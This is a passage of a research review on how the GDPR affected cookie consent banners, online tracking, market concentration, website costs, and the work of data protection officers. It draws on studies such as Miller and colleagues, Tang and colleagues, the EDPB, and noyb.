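Accept buttons can be vague too. Tang, Bui and Shin (2025), in *Navigating Cookie Consent Violations Across the Globe*, found sites that labelled theirs "Continue to Site" or "Close". An "X" in the corner is just as unclear, since visitors cannot tell whether closing the banner counts as consent. In a large crawl by Bouhoula and colleagues, cited by Tang and colleagues, 77.5% of EU sites treated closing the banner as consent.

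The evidence on labels is weaker than the evidence on hidden buttons. Soe and colleagues counted designs but did not test how readers responded, and their rate of nearly 100% depends on a broad definition of a dark pattern. Vague labels also tend to appear on the links that lead to a second screen, so the 17 to 23 points above probably already include part of their effect.

### Cookies that ignore the answer

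A site can also collect a refusal and then ignore it. In Bouhoula and colleagues' crawl, about two-thirds of the sites with a reject button did this. Tang and colleagues studied the problem in more detail in October 2024. From the 20,000 most popular websites worldwide, they selected those in English with a banner from OneTrust or Cookiebot, two large CMP companies. Their banners come with a list of the site's cookies and each cookie's category.

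The researchers' program refused every optional cookie category, reloaded the page, opened other pages on the site and recorded the cookies that the browser sent to servers. A cookie counted as an ignored refusal if the site itself listed it in a refused category, so the test did not depend on the researchers' view of which cookies track people.

For visits from Ireland, the results were:

- 86.09% of sites used at least one cookie that the visitor had refused.
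- 90.19% used at least one cookie that was missing from their list, so visitors had no way to refuse it.
- 3.82% fully respected the visitor's choices.

Cookies from Google and Meta were the most common among those set despite a refusal. If the 20,560 people who refused in the example above were spread evenly over sites like these, about 17,700 of them would still receive at least one cookie they had refused.

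This test was stricter than earlier ones. Tang and colleagues visited each site ten times and pooled the results, so a single stray cookie was enough for a site to fail. The sample covers two companies' banners and does not represent the whole web. The detection seems sound, since a manual check of 40 sites confirmed 92% of the ignored refusals.

Many of the failures may be mistakes. To block a tracker, a site's developer has to label the tracker's code with the right category and load the consent management platform's code before anything else. A tracker without a label runs even if the visitor refuses tracking. The scanners that compile the cookie lists also miss cookies that load only in certain situations, such as on pages with an embedded video. But a site that earns money from tracking has little reason to look for these faults, and visitors lose the same protection whether the faults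 are accidental or deliberate.

The record of the visitor's choice is much more reliable than the blocking. *Johnny Can't Revoke Consent Either* (Kancherla, Santos and colleagues, 2024) found that only 3 of 150 sites using the advertising industry's consent standard stored a record of consent after a visitor refused. A regulator who checked only these records would conclude that nearly all the sites had respected the refusal.

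### Consent that is hard to withdraw

Kancherla and colleagues mainly tested whether withdrawing consent is as easy as giving it. Between March and June 2024, they visited 158 of the world's most popular websites from within the EU, accepted cookies where a banner allowed it, and then looked for a way to withdraw consent.

About half of the sites (82) let visitors withdraw consent through an icon or link that took at most one step to reach. Another 35 put the option inside a privacy or cookie policy. On 32 sites, visitors had to withdraw outside the site, for example by clearing cookies in their browser or writing an email, and 9 sites offered no way to withdraw.

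On 69 of the 120 sites where visitors could withdraw consent within the same interface, advertising or analytics cookies remained in the browser afterwards. Tang and colleagues recorded cookies that the browser sent to a server, which are stronger evidence than leftover cookies. A leftover cookie still shows that the site did not remove it after the withdrawal.

Other companies may also keep using data they received with the visitor's consent. On 101 of 136 sites, at least one outside company that had learned of the consent did not learn of the withdrawal. On 45 of those sites, none of the companies learned of the withdrawal. The researchers could see only messages that passed through the browser, and some sites may notify partners directly from their own servers, so the true numbers may be lower.

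### Charging people who refuse

A pay-or-consent banner lets visitors either accept tracking or buy a subscription. Both buttons can be equally prominent, clearly labelled and on the first screen, and the site can honour either choice. Such a banner could avoid all the failures described so far while still making visitors pay to refuse tracking.

Grossman and colleagues classify these banners as "likely compliant". Most data protection authorities, including France's, accept them if the price is fair, although European regulators have no common position. Regulators have been more sceptical of cookie walls, which shut out everyone who refuses. In 2020, Nouwens and colleagues wrote that several regulators seemed inclined to treat cookie walls as illegal in many or all cases, but that the law remained unclear.

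The disagreement is about whether the fee is a price or a penalty. Publishers can argue, as TV2 did in its message to readers, that advertising pays for their content, so people who refuse it should contribute in another way. But a fee may fail the regulators' test that people can refuse without suffering for it. It is most likely to push people with little money into consenting.

A regulator that lets publishers charge readers who refuse tracking has to decide what price is fair, and the GDPR has no formula for that. A free version with ads based only on the page's content would avoid much of the problem, because readers could refuse tracking without paying and the publisher would still earn some ad revenue.

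### Is consent the right tool?

Some sites did give people a real choice. Grossman and colleagues rated 45% of the banners they assessed as fully compliant, and in Jha and colleagues' data, about one visitor in five used a reject button when it was easy to reach. Tang and colleagues found an average of 8.9 third-party cookies per site when they visited from Ireland and 29.0 from Michigan, a US state without a general privacy law. Even sites that fail a strict compliance test may therefore track Europeans less than Americans.

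Even a good reject button does not make consent informed. The banners that Nouwens and colleagues crawled in 2019 listed a median of 315 outside companies, and where sites described these companies, the text would have taken an average of about 32 minutes to read. In Jha and colleagues' logs, only 0.24% of visitors opened the cookie or privacy policy where the consent management platform could record both. Visitors accepted some optional cookies and refused others in only 647 of more than 4 million answers. In the experiment, visitors selected particular purposes or companies in 1.3% of answers.

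It is hard to know what people who click "accept" want. Some are probably content with tracking. In the experiment, participants who always accepted said afterwards that their answers matched their preferences, but also that they had clicked to make the window go away. Others complained that the pop-ups appeared too often and interrupted what they were doing. Nouwens and colleagues concluded that the problem may lie in asking for consent on every site. As alternatives, they suggested making browser settings legally binding or ruling that consent can never be valid when hundreds of companies receive the data.

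The evidence partly supports this criticism. Banners can collect a rough yes or no if both answers take one click, but they almost never collect the specific, informed choice that the GDPR describes. A single browser setting would therefore lose little of what banners collect now and would spare people most of the interruptions.

### The Digital Omnibus and browser signals

The European Commission proposed such a setting on 19 November 2025 in the data half of its Digital Omnibus, which is separate from the AI half that became law in July 2026. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) describes two new GDPR articles. Article 88a would have required sites to let people refuse with one click and to wait six months before asking again. Article 88b would have let browsers and operating systems signal the user's choice to websites, which would have had to obey it. Media companies were exempt,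 so news sites like those Soe and colleagues studied could have kept their banners.

One-click refusal would address the hidden refusal button, the design with the best evidence of harm. A browser signal would also make faint buttons and vague labels matter less, because many users would never need to see the banner. Neither measure would stop a site from setting cookies after a user refuses, unless regulators check which cookies it sets.

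The signal's opponents had different interests. The Capitol Forum's *EU Cookie Banner Cleanup Plan Faces Conflicting Pushback* reports that advertisers feared it would give browsers and operating systems too much power, and that Polish diplomats warned it would favor the largest technology companies. According to the privacy group noyb, Google lobbied against the provision even though it makes the most popular browser. *The Digital Omnibus and ePrivacy* (2026), from the digital rights group EDRi, argued instead that the Commission's cookie rules would create overlapping regimes with unclear boundaries.

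In June 2026, a draft from the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, dropped the browser signal but kept one-click refusal, as PPC Land reported in *EU Council drops cookie signal after Google lobbying*. In September, nineteen digital rights groups urged lawmakers to adopt the Commission's cookie proposal, according to Euractiv's *Simplification des bannières de cookies*. The Council's negotiating position of 21 October instead went further than the June draft and removed both articles, as Rijo (2026) explains in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*.

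| | Commission, November 2025 | Council, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Law that governs consent to cookies | GDPR if personal data is involved, otherwise the ePrivacy Directive | ePrivacy Directive |
| Uses that need no consent | Include aggregated audience measurement and security | Six listed purposes, including measuring ads matched only to the page |
| Wait before asking again after a refusal | Six months | Four months |
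| Duty to obey browser signals | Yes, except for media companies | None |

The Council's version would probably reduce the number of banners, because sites could count visitors and measure some advertising without asking for consent. People who refuse would also see fewer repeat requests. But they would still have to answer on each site, and penalties for breaking the cookie rule would remain national.

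None of this was law in December 2026. Members of the European Parliament had tabled more than 1,000 amendments, and negotiations with the Council can start only once Parliament has a position. In *Daten-Omnibus*, Cornelißen (2026) expects that position in February 2027. The existing consent rules continue to apply until Parliament and the Council agree on a text.

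## Did the GDPR reduce tracking itself?

The number of trackers on a website is a closer measure of the harm that the consent rules target than the design of its banner. In the most detailed long-run estimate, websites under the GDPR had about 15% fewer trackers than they would otherwise have had. Tracking still grew on those sites, but more slowly than elsewhere. The difference looks larger for people who never click "accept". In January 2025, popular sites contacted about half as many trackers for visitors in Germany and Spain as for visitors in eight countries outside the EU.

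Tracker counts have weaknesses too. A Google tracker that follows people across most of the web counts the same as one from a firm with a handful of clients, and the counts miss data that websites pass on from their own servers. But researchers can count trackers the same way before and after a law takes effect, and inside and outside its territory.

### Comparing websites under the law with websites outside it

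The number of trackers was already changing before the GDPR took effect in May 2018, so comparing counts before and after that date doesn't isolate the law's effect. Researchers can instead use difference-in-differences, where they measure the change among websites under the law and subtract the change among websites outside it over the same period. They use the outside group to estimate what would have happened without the law. This works only if both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount, which is called the parallel trends assumption.

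*The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Tracking* (Miller, Lukic and Skiera, 2024) applied the method to 294 websites from May 2017 to December 2019. The data came from WhoTracks.me, which collects reports from the browsers of people who use privacy tools such as Ghostery. The paper classed a site as European if it had an EU country's domain, such as .de, or drew more visitors from the EU than from elsewhere, which gave 67 European sites and 227 others.

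| Average trackers per site | Before the GDPR | After the GDPR | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| European sites | 16.6 | 22.8 | +6.2 |
| Other sites | 9.3 | 19.4 | +10.1 |
| Difference in change | | | −3.9 |

If the European sites had also added 10.1 trackers, they would have averaged 26.7. They averaged 22.8 instead, or 14.79% fewer. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.8 to 7.1 fewer trackers, so the data point to a reduction, but its size is uncertain. The journal version by Miller and colleagues (2026) reports the same main figures.

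The result depends heavily on the comparison group of non-European sites, whose tracker count more than doubled. The main estimate assumes that, without the GDPR, European sites would have added the same number of trackers, although they started with many more. If both groups would have grown by the same percentage, the effect is much larger, a reduction of about 39% in a version of the analysis that uses the logarithm of the tracker count. But the GDPR did less than either estimate suggests if the non-European sites were catching up. Miller and colleagues found no sign in the trends before May 2018 that the main estimate's assumption failed, but nobody can check what would have happened afterwards without the GDPR.

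They also repeated the analysis with other samples and comparisons:

- Without the data from March to June 2018, when many sites were preparing for the law, the reduction was 4.5 trackers.
- When an algorithm built the comparison group from sites with similar earlier trends, it was 5.3.
- When they compared EU users on European sites only with US users on non-European sites, it was 2.9.
- In a much larger sample of 29,735 sites, including sites with data for only some of the months, it was between 0.8 and 1.1.

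Every version shows a reduction, but the last one suggests that "four fewer trackers" shouldn't be applied to the whole web. Some of the gap may come from small sites that had few trackers to remove. Spillovers would instead make the measured difference too small, because some non-European sites probably made changes for their EU visitors and applied them to everyone.

### Which trackers declined

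The largest reduction was in the trackers that matter most for privacy, those that both collect personal data and share it with others. European sites had 2.2 fewer of these relative to the comparison group, and 0.9 fewer trackers that collect personal data without sharing it. These figures are approximate because Miller and colleagues sorted the trackers by what their privacy policies disclosed in 2021, and about a quarter had no matching entry.

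Analytics trackers, which measure how visitors use a site, declined by 0.9. The study found no statistically significant effect on advertising trackers, but there may still have been one. The category estimates add up to the total, and 1.7 of the 2.8 fewer non-essential trackers were neither analytics nor social media trackers. Advertising is by far the largest remaining category, so it probably accounts for part of that reduction. European sites still averaged about ten advertising trackers over the whole period, compared with about six on other sites.

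Sites also cut some essential trackers, which the consent rules were not meant to discourage. They had 1.2 fewer on average, mainly from networks that deliver images and code quickly. Miller and colleagues count this as an unintended harm, because users may get slower or less complete pages.

News sites showed no significant reduction in trackers, while other sites had about six fewer. Miller (2025), in *Did EU Data Laws Really Rein in Online Tracking?*, attributes the news sites' heavy tracking to their dependence on advertising revenue. But the sample included only 29 news publishers, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

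### The fall and rebound in 2018

Studies focused on 2018 found that tracking fell sharply but recovered within months. For *Privacy & market concentration* (2022), Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg visited 27,303 popular websites 14 times between 23 May and early December 2018, using a French internet address and not clicking on consent banners. The average site loaded code from 14.5 outside companies just before the GDPR applied and from 12.4 a week later, a drop of 15%. Three quarters of this drop came within days of the deadline. By December the average had risen to 14.9.

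By contrast, sites used 24% fewer advertising vendors in the first week and still used 6% fewer at the end of the year. The later result was almost the reverse, with no clear reduction in advertising trackers. One possible reason is that the WhoTracks.me data include people who clicked "accept", so trackers that sites had moved behind a consent button would still appear. But Johnson and colleagues found little sign that sites were waiting for consent in 2018, so this can't be the whole explanation.

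Their study had no comparison group, because they judged that the GDPR also influenced foreign websites and foreign users. Vendor use had grown by about 6% in the year before the law. At that rate, sites would have used about 15 vendors by December without the GDPR, almost exactly the number they did use. By this rough calculation, the overall effect had disappeared and only the cut in advertising vendors remained.

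A longer record suggests that the effect lasted. *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance* (Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues, 2022) followed more than 110,000 websites from a year before the GDPR applied to six months after. Sites contacted fewer outside domains as soon as it applied, but the earlier upward trend then resumed from a lower level. The use of third-party cookies, which are set by companies other than the site itself, stayed down. The decline was strongest among less popular sites and for vendors that disclosed collecting personal data. It also appeared on non-EU sites serving non-EU users, to which the law did not apply.

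The news industry is the best-documented case of a rebound. For *Does Privacy Regulation Harm Content Providers?*, Lefrere, Warberg and colleagues (2022) visited 909 European and American news and media sites until November 2019, connecting from both sides of the Atlantic. Tracking fell at first in both groups, then rose again on the European sites several months later. In the abstract of the final version, Lefrere and colleagues (2026) no longer mention the rebound and report that European sites reduced tracking at higher rates than American ones. Both findings can be true, since European sites could have restored some trackers and still have cut more than American ones.

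*Clash of the Trackers* (Solomos, Ilia and colleagues, 2019) found no rebound in six crawls of 5,100 popular sites, made from within the EU between September 2017 and April 2019. The median site contacted almost ten trackers until January 2018 and about half as many in April 2019. The study counted only companies on a widely used blocking list that its maintainers kept updating, so the result may depend partly on the list. It also had no comparison group, so it could not show how much of the decline was due to the GDPR.

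The studies give stronger evidence for an immediate reduction in tracking than for a lasting one. A return to the old level doesn't prove that the law had stopped working, since tracking might have grown well beyond that level without it. The main evidence for this is that trackers doubled in Miller and colleagues' comparison group.

### The same websites seen from different countries

To compare tracking inside and outside the EU, *Exploring the Cookieverse* (Rasaii, Singh and colleagues, 2023) crawled the same 10,000 popular websites from eight locations, two of them in the EU, in early 2022. Before visitors clicked on a cookie banner, 43% of the sites sent more tracking cookies to those outside the EU than to those inside it.

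*Global Web, Local Privacy?* (Yu, Yin and Zimmeck, 2026) found that popular websites connected to fewer trackers when visited from the EU. Identical rented virtual computers in ten countries crawled 525 globally popular .com sites in January 2025. A browser extension recorded each site's connections to advertising, analytics and social media trackers for 60 seconds, and the crawler did not interact with consent banners. On the 420 sites that loaded in all ten countries, the average was 4.8 tracker connections in the two EU countries and 9.7 elsewhere, or 50.5% fewer in the EU. Germany had the fewest, at 4.2, followed by Spain at 5.3. The US, measured from California, had 11.7 and Australia 11.2.

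Differences between European and American businesses can't explain the gap, because the websites were the same. But the gap applies only to people who have not consented. Yu and colleagues also clicked "accept" by hand on a random sample of 36 of these sites. In Germany, doing nothing led to 48.5% fewer tracker connections than accepting. At that ratio, a German visitor who accepted tracking on all 420 sites would encounter about 8 connections per site, not far below the 9.7 that visitors outside the EU encountered without clicking anything.

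Most people accept consent banners. In Jha and colleagues' logs, about four in five did so even when refusing took one click. If that share held in Germany, and refusing led to the same tracking as doing nothing, people who answered banners would encounter an average of about 7.4 connections per site, roughly a quarter fewer than outside the EU. This is only a rough estimate because it combines figures from different years and samples and ignores the banners that visitors outside the EU accept.

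Differences in what the studies counted help explain why one reports a reduction of 15% and another a gap of 50%. WhoTracks.me pools reports from many users, so it counts a tracker even if only users who accepted tracking encountered it. Yu and colleagues counted only trackers that loaded before anyone accepted. If a site stops ten trackers from loading until a user clicks a consent button, it shows no improvement on the first measure and a large one on the second.

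### Enforcement or the opt-in rule?

In a Google-funded study, Yu and colleagues suggest that active enforcement helps explain the low numbers in Germany and Spain, though they acknowledge that their data show only a correlation. The effect of enforcement is hard to isolate because, by their own classification, the ten countries also differ in whether sites may not track people until they agree (opt-in) or may track them until they object (opt-out).

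| Enforcement | Opt-in rule | Opt-out rule |
|---|---|---|
| High | Germany, Spain | None |
| Medium | South Korea | Australia, Canada, US (California) |
| Low | Brazil, India, Singapore, South Africa | None |

Germany and Spain are the only countries in the study with high enforcement, and both have an opt-in rule. The study therefore can't show whether strict enforcement would reduce tracking as much under an opt-out rule, which doesn't require asking first.

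All five opt-in countries outside the EU had more tracking on the shared sites than Germany and Spain, which suggests that an opt-in law alone is not enough to reduce tracking. But Germany and Spain also share the GDPR, the ePrivacy Directive and the threat of fines based on worldwide turnover. Many companies set up their websites for the EU as a whole, and 68 of the 420 sites showed a banner only in Germany and Spain. In effect, the study has one example of high enforcement, the EU, and any feature that sets the EU apart could explain the lower tracking there.

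The enforcement ratings are also broad. Yu and colleagues support the high rating with 833 fines across the EU for processing data without a sufficient legal basis, worth about €3 billion in total, many of them unrelated to cookies. A better test would compare EU countries that have active regulators with those that have passive ones, because they share the same law.

Tracking on local websites probably depends on local business models as well as the law. Only 44.6% of popular sites under Germany's .de domain contacted any tracker, compared with 96.0% of those under Australia's domain. But South Korean sites contacted about as few trackers on average as Spanish ones, even though only 1.8% of the South Korean sites showed a banner and the study rates the country's enforcement as medium.

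### How a widely broken law can still reduce tracking

These results are consistent with the low compliance rates for banners, because a site that reduces its tracking without stopping it still fails a pass-or-fail compliance test. Suppose that ten websites each contact 10 trackers before a visitor has answered the banner. After a law forbids this, two sites stop completely and the other eight cut back to 6 trackers each. Eight of the ten sites still break the law, but the average falls from 10 trackers to 4.8.

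The 2025 crawl shows something similar on real sites. In every country, including Germany and Spain, at least 66% of the shared sites contacted a tracker before the visitor had agreed to anything. Yu and colleagues read EU law as requiring consent before such a connection, so most of these sites were probably breaking the law in Germany and Spain. Still, the sites made half as many connections for visitors in the EU as for visitors outside it.

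Substantive compliance was most common where sites had the least revenue to lose. A site can reduce its legal risk by dropping vendors that bring in little money and keeping its most profitable trackers. Johnson and colleagues found that sites with a small share of EU visitors cut more vendors than sites with a large share or none. They suggest this may be because a site with few European visitors earns little from tracking them but risks a fine based on its worldwide turnover. Lefrere and colleagues likewise found that the strongest and most lasting cuts came from news sites that did not depend on European readers.

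In Miller and colleagues' main estimate, the GDPR reduced the average number of trackers on European sites by about four, from the 27 expected without the GDPR to 23. This improved privacy, but sites still had six more trackers on average than before the law. Many companies could still track a person visiting one of these sites, so the GDPR made tracking less intense without changing the business model behind it.

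### Did Google and Facebook benefit?

When websites drop vendors, they may keep the large ones, which offer better products or seem legally safer. This can strengthen a dominant company even if it loses customers. Suppose Google's code runs on 80 sites and a small rival's on 20. If Google drops to 76 and the rival to 14, Google's share of the total rises from 80% to 84%.

In a large study, Johnson and colleagues found that a week after the GDPR began to apply, concentration had risen by 17% among web technology vendors and by 25.3% among advertising vendors. Google and Facebook accounted for the increase. Concentration rose whether or not sites asked for consent, which suggests that websites' decisions caused the increase, rather than users' trust in familiar names. Peukert and colleagues also found that Google lost less than its competitors and gained market share in advertising and analytics.

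Much of the increase was temporary. Overall concentration had returned to its earlier level by the end of 2018, although advertising remained 6.3% more concentrated. Lefrere and colleagues saw many tracking companies return to European news sites after a few months. Miller and colleagues found that, over the longer period, sites had 2.4 fewer trackers from providers with a high market share but no significant drop in trackers from small providers. They conclude that the GDPR did not increase concentration.

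The disagreement is partly about what to measure. A count of trackers from large and small providers does not measure Google's position as a single company, and a snapshot taken one week after the deadline is little guide to the following years. There is good evidence that the GDPR gave the largest firms a short-term advantage, some evidence that the advantage lasted longer in advertising, and weak evidence that the GDPR permanently changed the market.

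### Costs for websites, apps and investors

Websites also lost traffic. Miller, Skiera and Schmitt (2024), in *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Usage*, examined 6,387 sites in 13 countries and estimated that the GDPR reduced weekly visits by 4.88% after three months and 10.02% after 18 months. The smallest tenth of the sites lost 21.49% of their visits and the largest tenth lost 9.04%. Nearly a quarter of the sites gained visits, so some activity seems to have moved between sites. They think the decline more likely happened because sites found it harder to reach new visitors through targeted advertising than because banners drove people away.

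*Regulating Privacy Online* (Goldberg, Johnson and Shriver, 2024) found a 12% reduction in page views by EU users and in website revenue, as recorded by Adobe's analytics platform for 1,084 online firms. The platform may no longer count visits or purchases by people who refuse analytics cookies, so firms may still have earned some of the revenue that appears lost. These estimates exclude what companies spent on lawyers, staff and compliance software.

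Before the GDPR, the advertising industry warned that restrictions on data would leave less free content online. Lefrere and colleagues tested this prediction on news sites and found a small reduction in page views per visitor, but no significant effect on the amount of new content or on readers' engagement with it on social media. European sites were no more likely than American ones to close or to put their articles behind a paywall. Many European sites had kept or restored much of their tracking, so the result doesn't show that they could have done without it.

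Other studies show signs of harm to innovation. Lefrere and colleagues, summarising earlier research, report that Jia and colleagues (2021) found a decline in investment in emerging European technology firms relative to American ones. Janssen and colleagues (2022) found that more mobile apps left the market after the GDPR and fewer entered it, which reduced the benefit that consumers got from apps. Whether these exits were harmful depends on which apps disappeared. Losing a useful app from a small developer is a harm, but lawmakers may have intended to drive out apps that existed mainly to harvest data. App exits also don't show whether the remaining apps track people less, and neither do the tracking estimates above, because they cover only websites.

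## What did privacy officers, consultants and compliance software change inside organisations?

The GDPR gave data protection staff a formal place in hundreds of thousands of organisations, and a market for compliance software grew with them. Most data protection officers (DPOs) report that their organisation consults them and follows their advice. But in a 2025 survey, 82% of privacy professionals working for controllers said that risk assessments reach a predefined outcome. Consent software often came with default settings that steered visitors towards accepting. The law clearly changed who takes part in decisions about personal data, but the evidence that it changed the decisions themselves is much weaker.

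### A larger profession and a new software market

By 2023, more than 700,000 organisations in the European Economic Area had registered a data protection officer (DPO). Before the GDPR, many member states did not require anyone to appoint one. The count comes from the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), the profession's own body, which has an interest in the profession's growth. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), through which the national data protection authorities (DPAs) coordinate their work, cites the figure in *2023 Coordinated Enforcement Action, Designation and Position of Data Protection Officers* (2024).

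The figure counts organisations rather than people or full-time jobs. For the EDPB's review, 25 authorities investigated the position of DPOs in 2023 and collected 17,490 completed questionnaires. In the median country, 34% of DPOs served several organisations and only 46% worked full time in the role. About 14% of the replies came from organisations that had appointed a DPO without having to, so some employers evidently wanted the expertise. Nearly half of the DPOs had at least six years' experience in the role, which means they had started before the GDPR applied. The GDPR therefore added newcomers to an existing profession.

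Consent software spread quickly too. Dimova and colleagues found code from a consent management platform (CMP) on 11.60% of the websites in their sample in 2018 and on 40.29% six years later, an increase from 1,318 sites to 4,578. In 2018, more than half of the sites with a CMP used a simple framework called Cookies Consent, but by September 2024 only 6% did. Larger commercial products replaced it. Cookiebot grew from 136 sites to 1,090 and OneTrust from 11 to 917, and together they accounted for 44% of the sites with a CMP. Code from Google's Funding Choices appeared on another 16%, although some of those sites may use it only to deal with ad blockers.

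Dimova and colleagues conclude that website owners had become more willing to pay for compliance, or at least for the appearance of it. Market growth and the number of data protection officers aren't enough to show which they were paying for.

### Two accounts of what privacy officers do

Bamberger and Mulligan give a more optimistic account in *Privacy on the Books and on the Ground* (2011). They interviewed chief privacy officers whom their peers had named as leaders in the field. American privacy law looked weak on paper, but these officers described a shift from procedures such as notice and consent towards the more substantive aim of not violating consumers' expectations. Bamberger and Mulligan attribute this shift to pressure from the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, together with advocates, the media, the market and the growing privacy profession.

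*Privacy on the Ground* later extended the research to Germany, France, Spain and the UK. According to the publisher's summary, companies in more rule-bound countries, such as France and Spain, tended towards "compliance processes, not embedded privacy practices". This makes the research less reassuring about the GDPR than it first appears. It found that privacy officers with enough power can bring privacy into product decisions, but also that detailed legal duties may take up their time instead.

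The interviews predate the GDPR, so they can't show what it changed. Officers known as leaders are also likely to have more influence than most. The profession had reason to welcome the findings. In IAPP's *Bamberger, Mulligan talk 'Privacy on the Ground'*, which viewers can watch for professional education credits, Mulligan tells privacy professionals that earlier debates had missed their crucial role.

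The opposing account draws on the sociologist Lauren Edelman's theory of symbolic compliance, also called legal endogeneity. Edelman developed it by studying how American employers responded to laws against race and sex discrimination. Waldman (2020), in *Privacy Law's False Promise*, applies it to privacy. The process has four main steps:

1. Lawmakers write a rule that is vague or mainly concerns procedure, so the people who carry it out have to decide what it means.
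2. Compliance staff interpret it with the company's interests in mind. They ask how to avoid lawsuits and investigations more than how to protect people.
3. The company creates visible structures, such as a policy, a training course, an audit or a new office.
4. Once such structures are common, judges and regulators accept them as evidence that the company has obeyed the law.

This theory differs from a complaint about box-ticking in its last step, where courts treat a company's formal structures as compliance. A company that complies only formally then no longer risks a penalty if an inspector looks closely, and the structures become what the law means in practice. Edelman found that courts did this with anti-discrimination policies and diversity offices that had little power to change how employers treated people.

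Waldman's evidence includes interviews with engineers, privacy professionals and vendor executives, as well as product demonstrations and industry webinars. Waldman accepts that many privacy professionals work hard to protect consumers, but argues that they face strong pressure to put efficiency and innovation first. In an earlier article, *Designing Without Privacy* (2017), Waldman accepts Bamberger and Mulligan's finding about empowered officers and examines what happens further down the company. A chief privacy officer can write a good policy, but engineers design the product, and Waldman argues that they often build a narrow version of privacy law into it.

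Both accounts could be accurate, but for different companies. If Bamberger and Mulligan's account holds widely, DPOs should hear about projects early, have the resources to examine them and see their advice change the result. Under Edelman's theory, DPOs and documents would be common but have little influence, and regulators would seldom check whether they had any effect.

### How much influence do DPOs have?

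The EDPB's review is the largest source of evidence on the first account. The table gives averages across countries, with separate figures for questionnaires completed by organisations and by DPOs.

| Share of replies | Organisations | DPOs |
|---|---|---|
| The DPO is consulted on all data protection issues | 27.9% | 20.8% |
| The DPO always has enough information | 54.7% | 39.5% |
| The organisation follows the DPO's opinions "very well" | 60.7% | 47.3% |

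Organisations rated themselves higher than DPOs did on all three questions. Some of the gap may reflect differences between countries, because most authorities surveyed only organisations or only DPOs. The two groups agreed more closely on less demanding measures. About 53% of each group said the organisation consults the DPO at least three-quarters of the time. Among DPOs, 85% said the organisation follows their opinions well or very well.

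These answers don't support the view that most DPOs are merely decorative, but they also don't show how much DPOs change their organisations. An officer who expects management to reject a difficult recommendation may never make it, and the organisation will then appear to follow advice well. The reasons for rejecting advice would be more informative, but in the median country only 35% of respondents said the organisation always records them.

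DPOs' resources vary widely. In the four countries where authorities questioned only private organisations, an average of 91% of respondents considered the DPO's resources sufficient. In the six where they questioned only public bodies, an average of 66% did. Public bodies were also less likely to give the DPO a deputy or a budget. Public bodies must appoint a DPO whatever they do with personal data, but that duty evidently did not ensure that the DPO had sufficient resources.

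The GDPR also tries to protect DPOs from pressure. In the median country, 14% of respondents said that the DPO receives instructions on how to do the job, which the law forbids. At most 4.35% in any country reported that an organisation had dismissed or penalised its DPO for doing the work. But on average, 17% said that the DPO is not expected to report to the highest level of management. The most common arrangement was one or two reports a year.

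About 30% of DPOs are outside contractors, and their other work can create conflicts of interest. One authority found law firms that served as a company's DPO and might also defend it in court over data protection. Another found an external DPO who acted for both a controller and its processor, although the controller is supposed to monitor the processor. Several authorities worried that external DPOs take on too many clients to give each one enough time.

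The review probably makes the position of DPOs look better than it is. Organisations completed 86% of the questionnaires and had a reason to present themselves well. Only 12 respondents admitted that they had failed to appoint a DPO when the law required one, which the EDPB considers very unlikely to reflect the true extent of the problem. The averages also give every country equal weight, although one authority processed 10 replies and another 10,257.

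### Which duties do professionals find useful?

The people who do the paperwork have a more direct view of what it achieves. The privacy group noyb surveyed DPOs, consultants and other data protection professionals in July 2025 for *Evidence-Based GDPR Optimisation* (2026). It analysed 510 of the 1,190 responses, excluding people who had skipped more than a quarter of the questions or whose companies are not subject to the GDPR. The table summarises how respondents rated some of the main duties.

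| Duty | Workload | Benefit to the people whose data is used |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy notices | High | Very high |
| Security | Considerable | Very high |
| Answering requests for access to data | Fairly low | High |
| Notifying data breaches | Not a major burden | Fairly high |
| Records of processing | High | Opinions split, slightly favourable |
| Data protection impact assessments | Substantial | Limited |
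| Rules on sending data abroad | Considerable | Little |

noyb campaigns for stricter enforcement and recruited respondents through its newsletter and social media accounts, so the sample probably overrepresents people who share its concerns. Most respondents worked for organisations with at least 500 employees. Their estimates of time spent were also too high, adding up to more than a realistic working week, so only the comparison between duties is useful. However, the respondents did not dismiss compliance work in general. They rated several demanding duties as valuable, which makes their criticism of others more credible.

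The duties that data protection officers valued most tend to involve someone outside the compliance team. A person who requests their data can see whether the answer is complete, and attackers will test weak security whatever the written policy. An impact assessment normally stays in the organisation's files, where few outsiders can challenge it. Privacy notices don't fit this pattern well, because officers also rated them highly though few people read them. Writing a notice may still help an organisation discover what it does with data.

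Contracts with processors are the clearest case of formal compliance in the survey. Every controller that uses an outside company to process personal data must sign a contract containing the same legally required elements, and noyb estimates that more than 100 million such contracts exist in the EU. About 80% of respondents called these contracts hardly enforceable and mere "paper compliance".

Under the law, the controller gives the processor instructions, but 85% of respondents agreed that processors often have the stronger market position. A small firm that rents servers from Amazon, Google or Microsoft usually has to accept the supplier's terms. These terms can impose high charges when the controller exercises its rights, such as inspecting the processor, or require any claim to go to a US court. The firm then has a valid document on file but little control over its data. The European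 Commission published standard contracts in 2021, but 70% of respondents said these had not solved the underlying problem.

### Impact assessments with a predetermined result

A data protection impact assessment (DPIA) is supposed to influence a project before the organisation starts using the data. But 82% of professionals at controllers say that risk assessments produce a predefined outcome, which means that management decides first and the assessment then justifies the decision. noyb concludes that these assessments serve to legitimise processing rather than to stop processing that is too risky.

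The 82% is a share of professionals, so it does not mean that four out of five DPIAs changed nothing. The question also covered risk assessments in general, not just DPIAs. An assessment can confirm a decision to go ahead and still lead to better security or a shorter storage period. A stronger test would compare project plans before and after the assessment and count the changes, which an opinion survey can't do. Still, the respondents work with these assessments and have no obvious reason to belittle their own work.

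The EDPB's findings suggest that assessments may be weak partly because some DPOs review their own work. The GDPR requires the controller to carry out the DPIA and ask the DPO for advice, so the person who writes the assessment should not also check it. But in the median country, 33% of respondents said that the DPO drafts or carries out DPIAs. When the DPO does this, the managers who want the project may never have to think through its risks themselves.

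Other organisations involve the DPO too little. Monitoring DPIAs was the task respondents were least likely to assign to the DPO. In the median country 70% assigned it, and in the lowest 31%, although some organisations may never have needed a DPIA. An earlier EDPB review of cloud services in the public sector found that in most cases the DPO was not closely involved in the assessment.

The AI Act has its own assessment duties. An assessment is more likely to change a project if someone other than the assessment's author reviews it while management can still reject the project.

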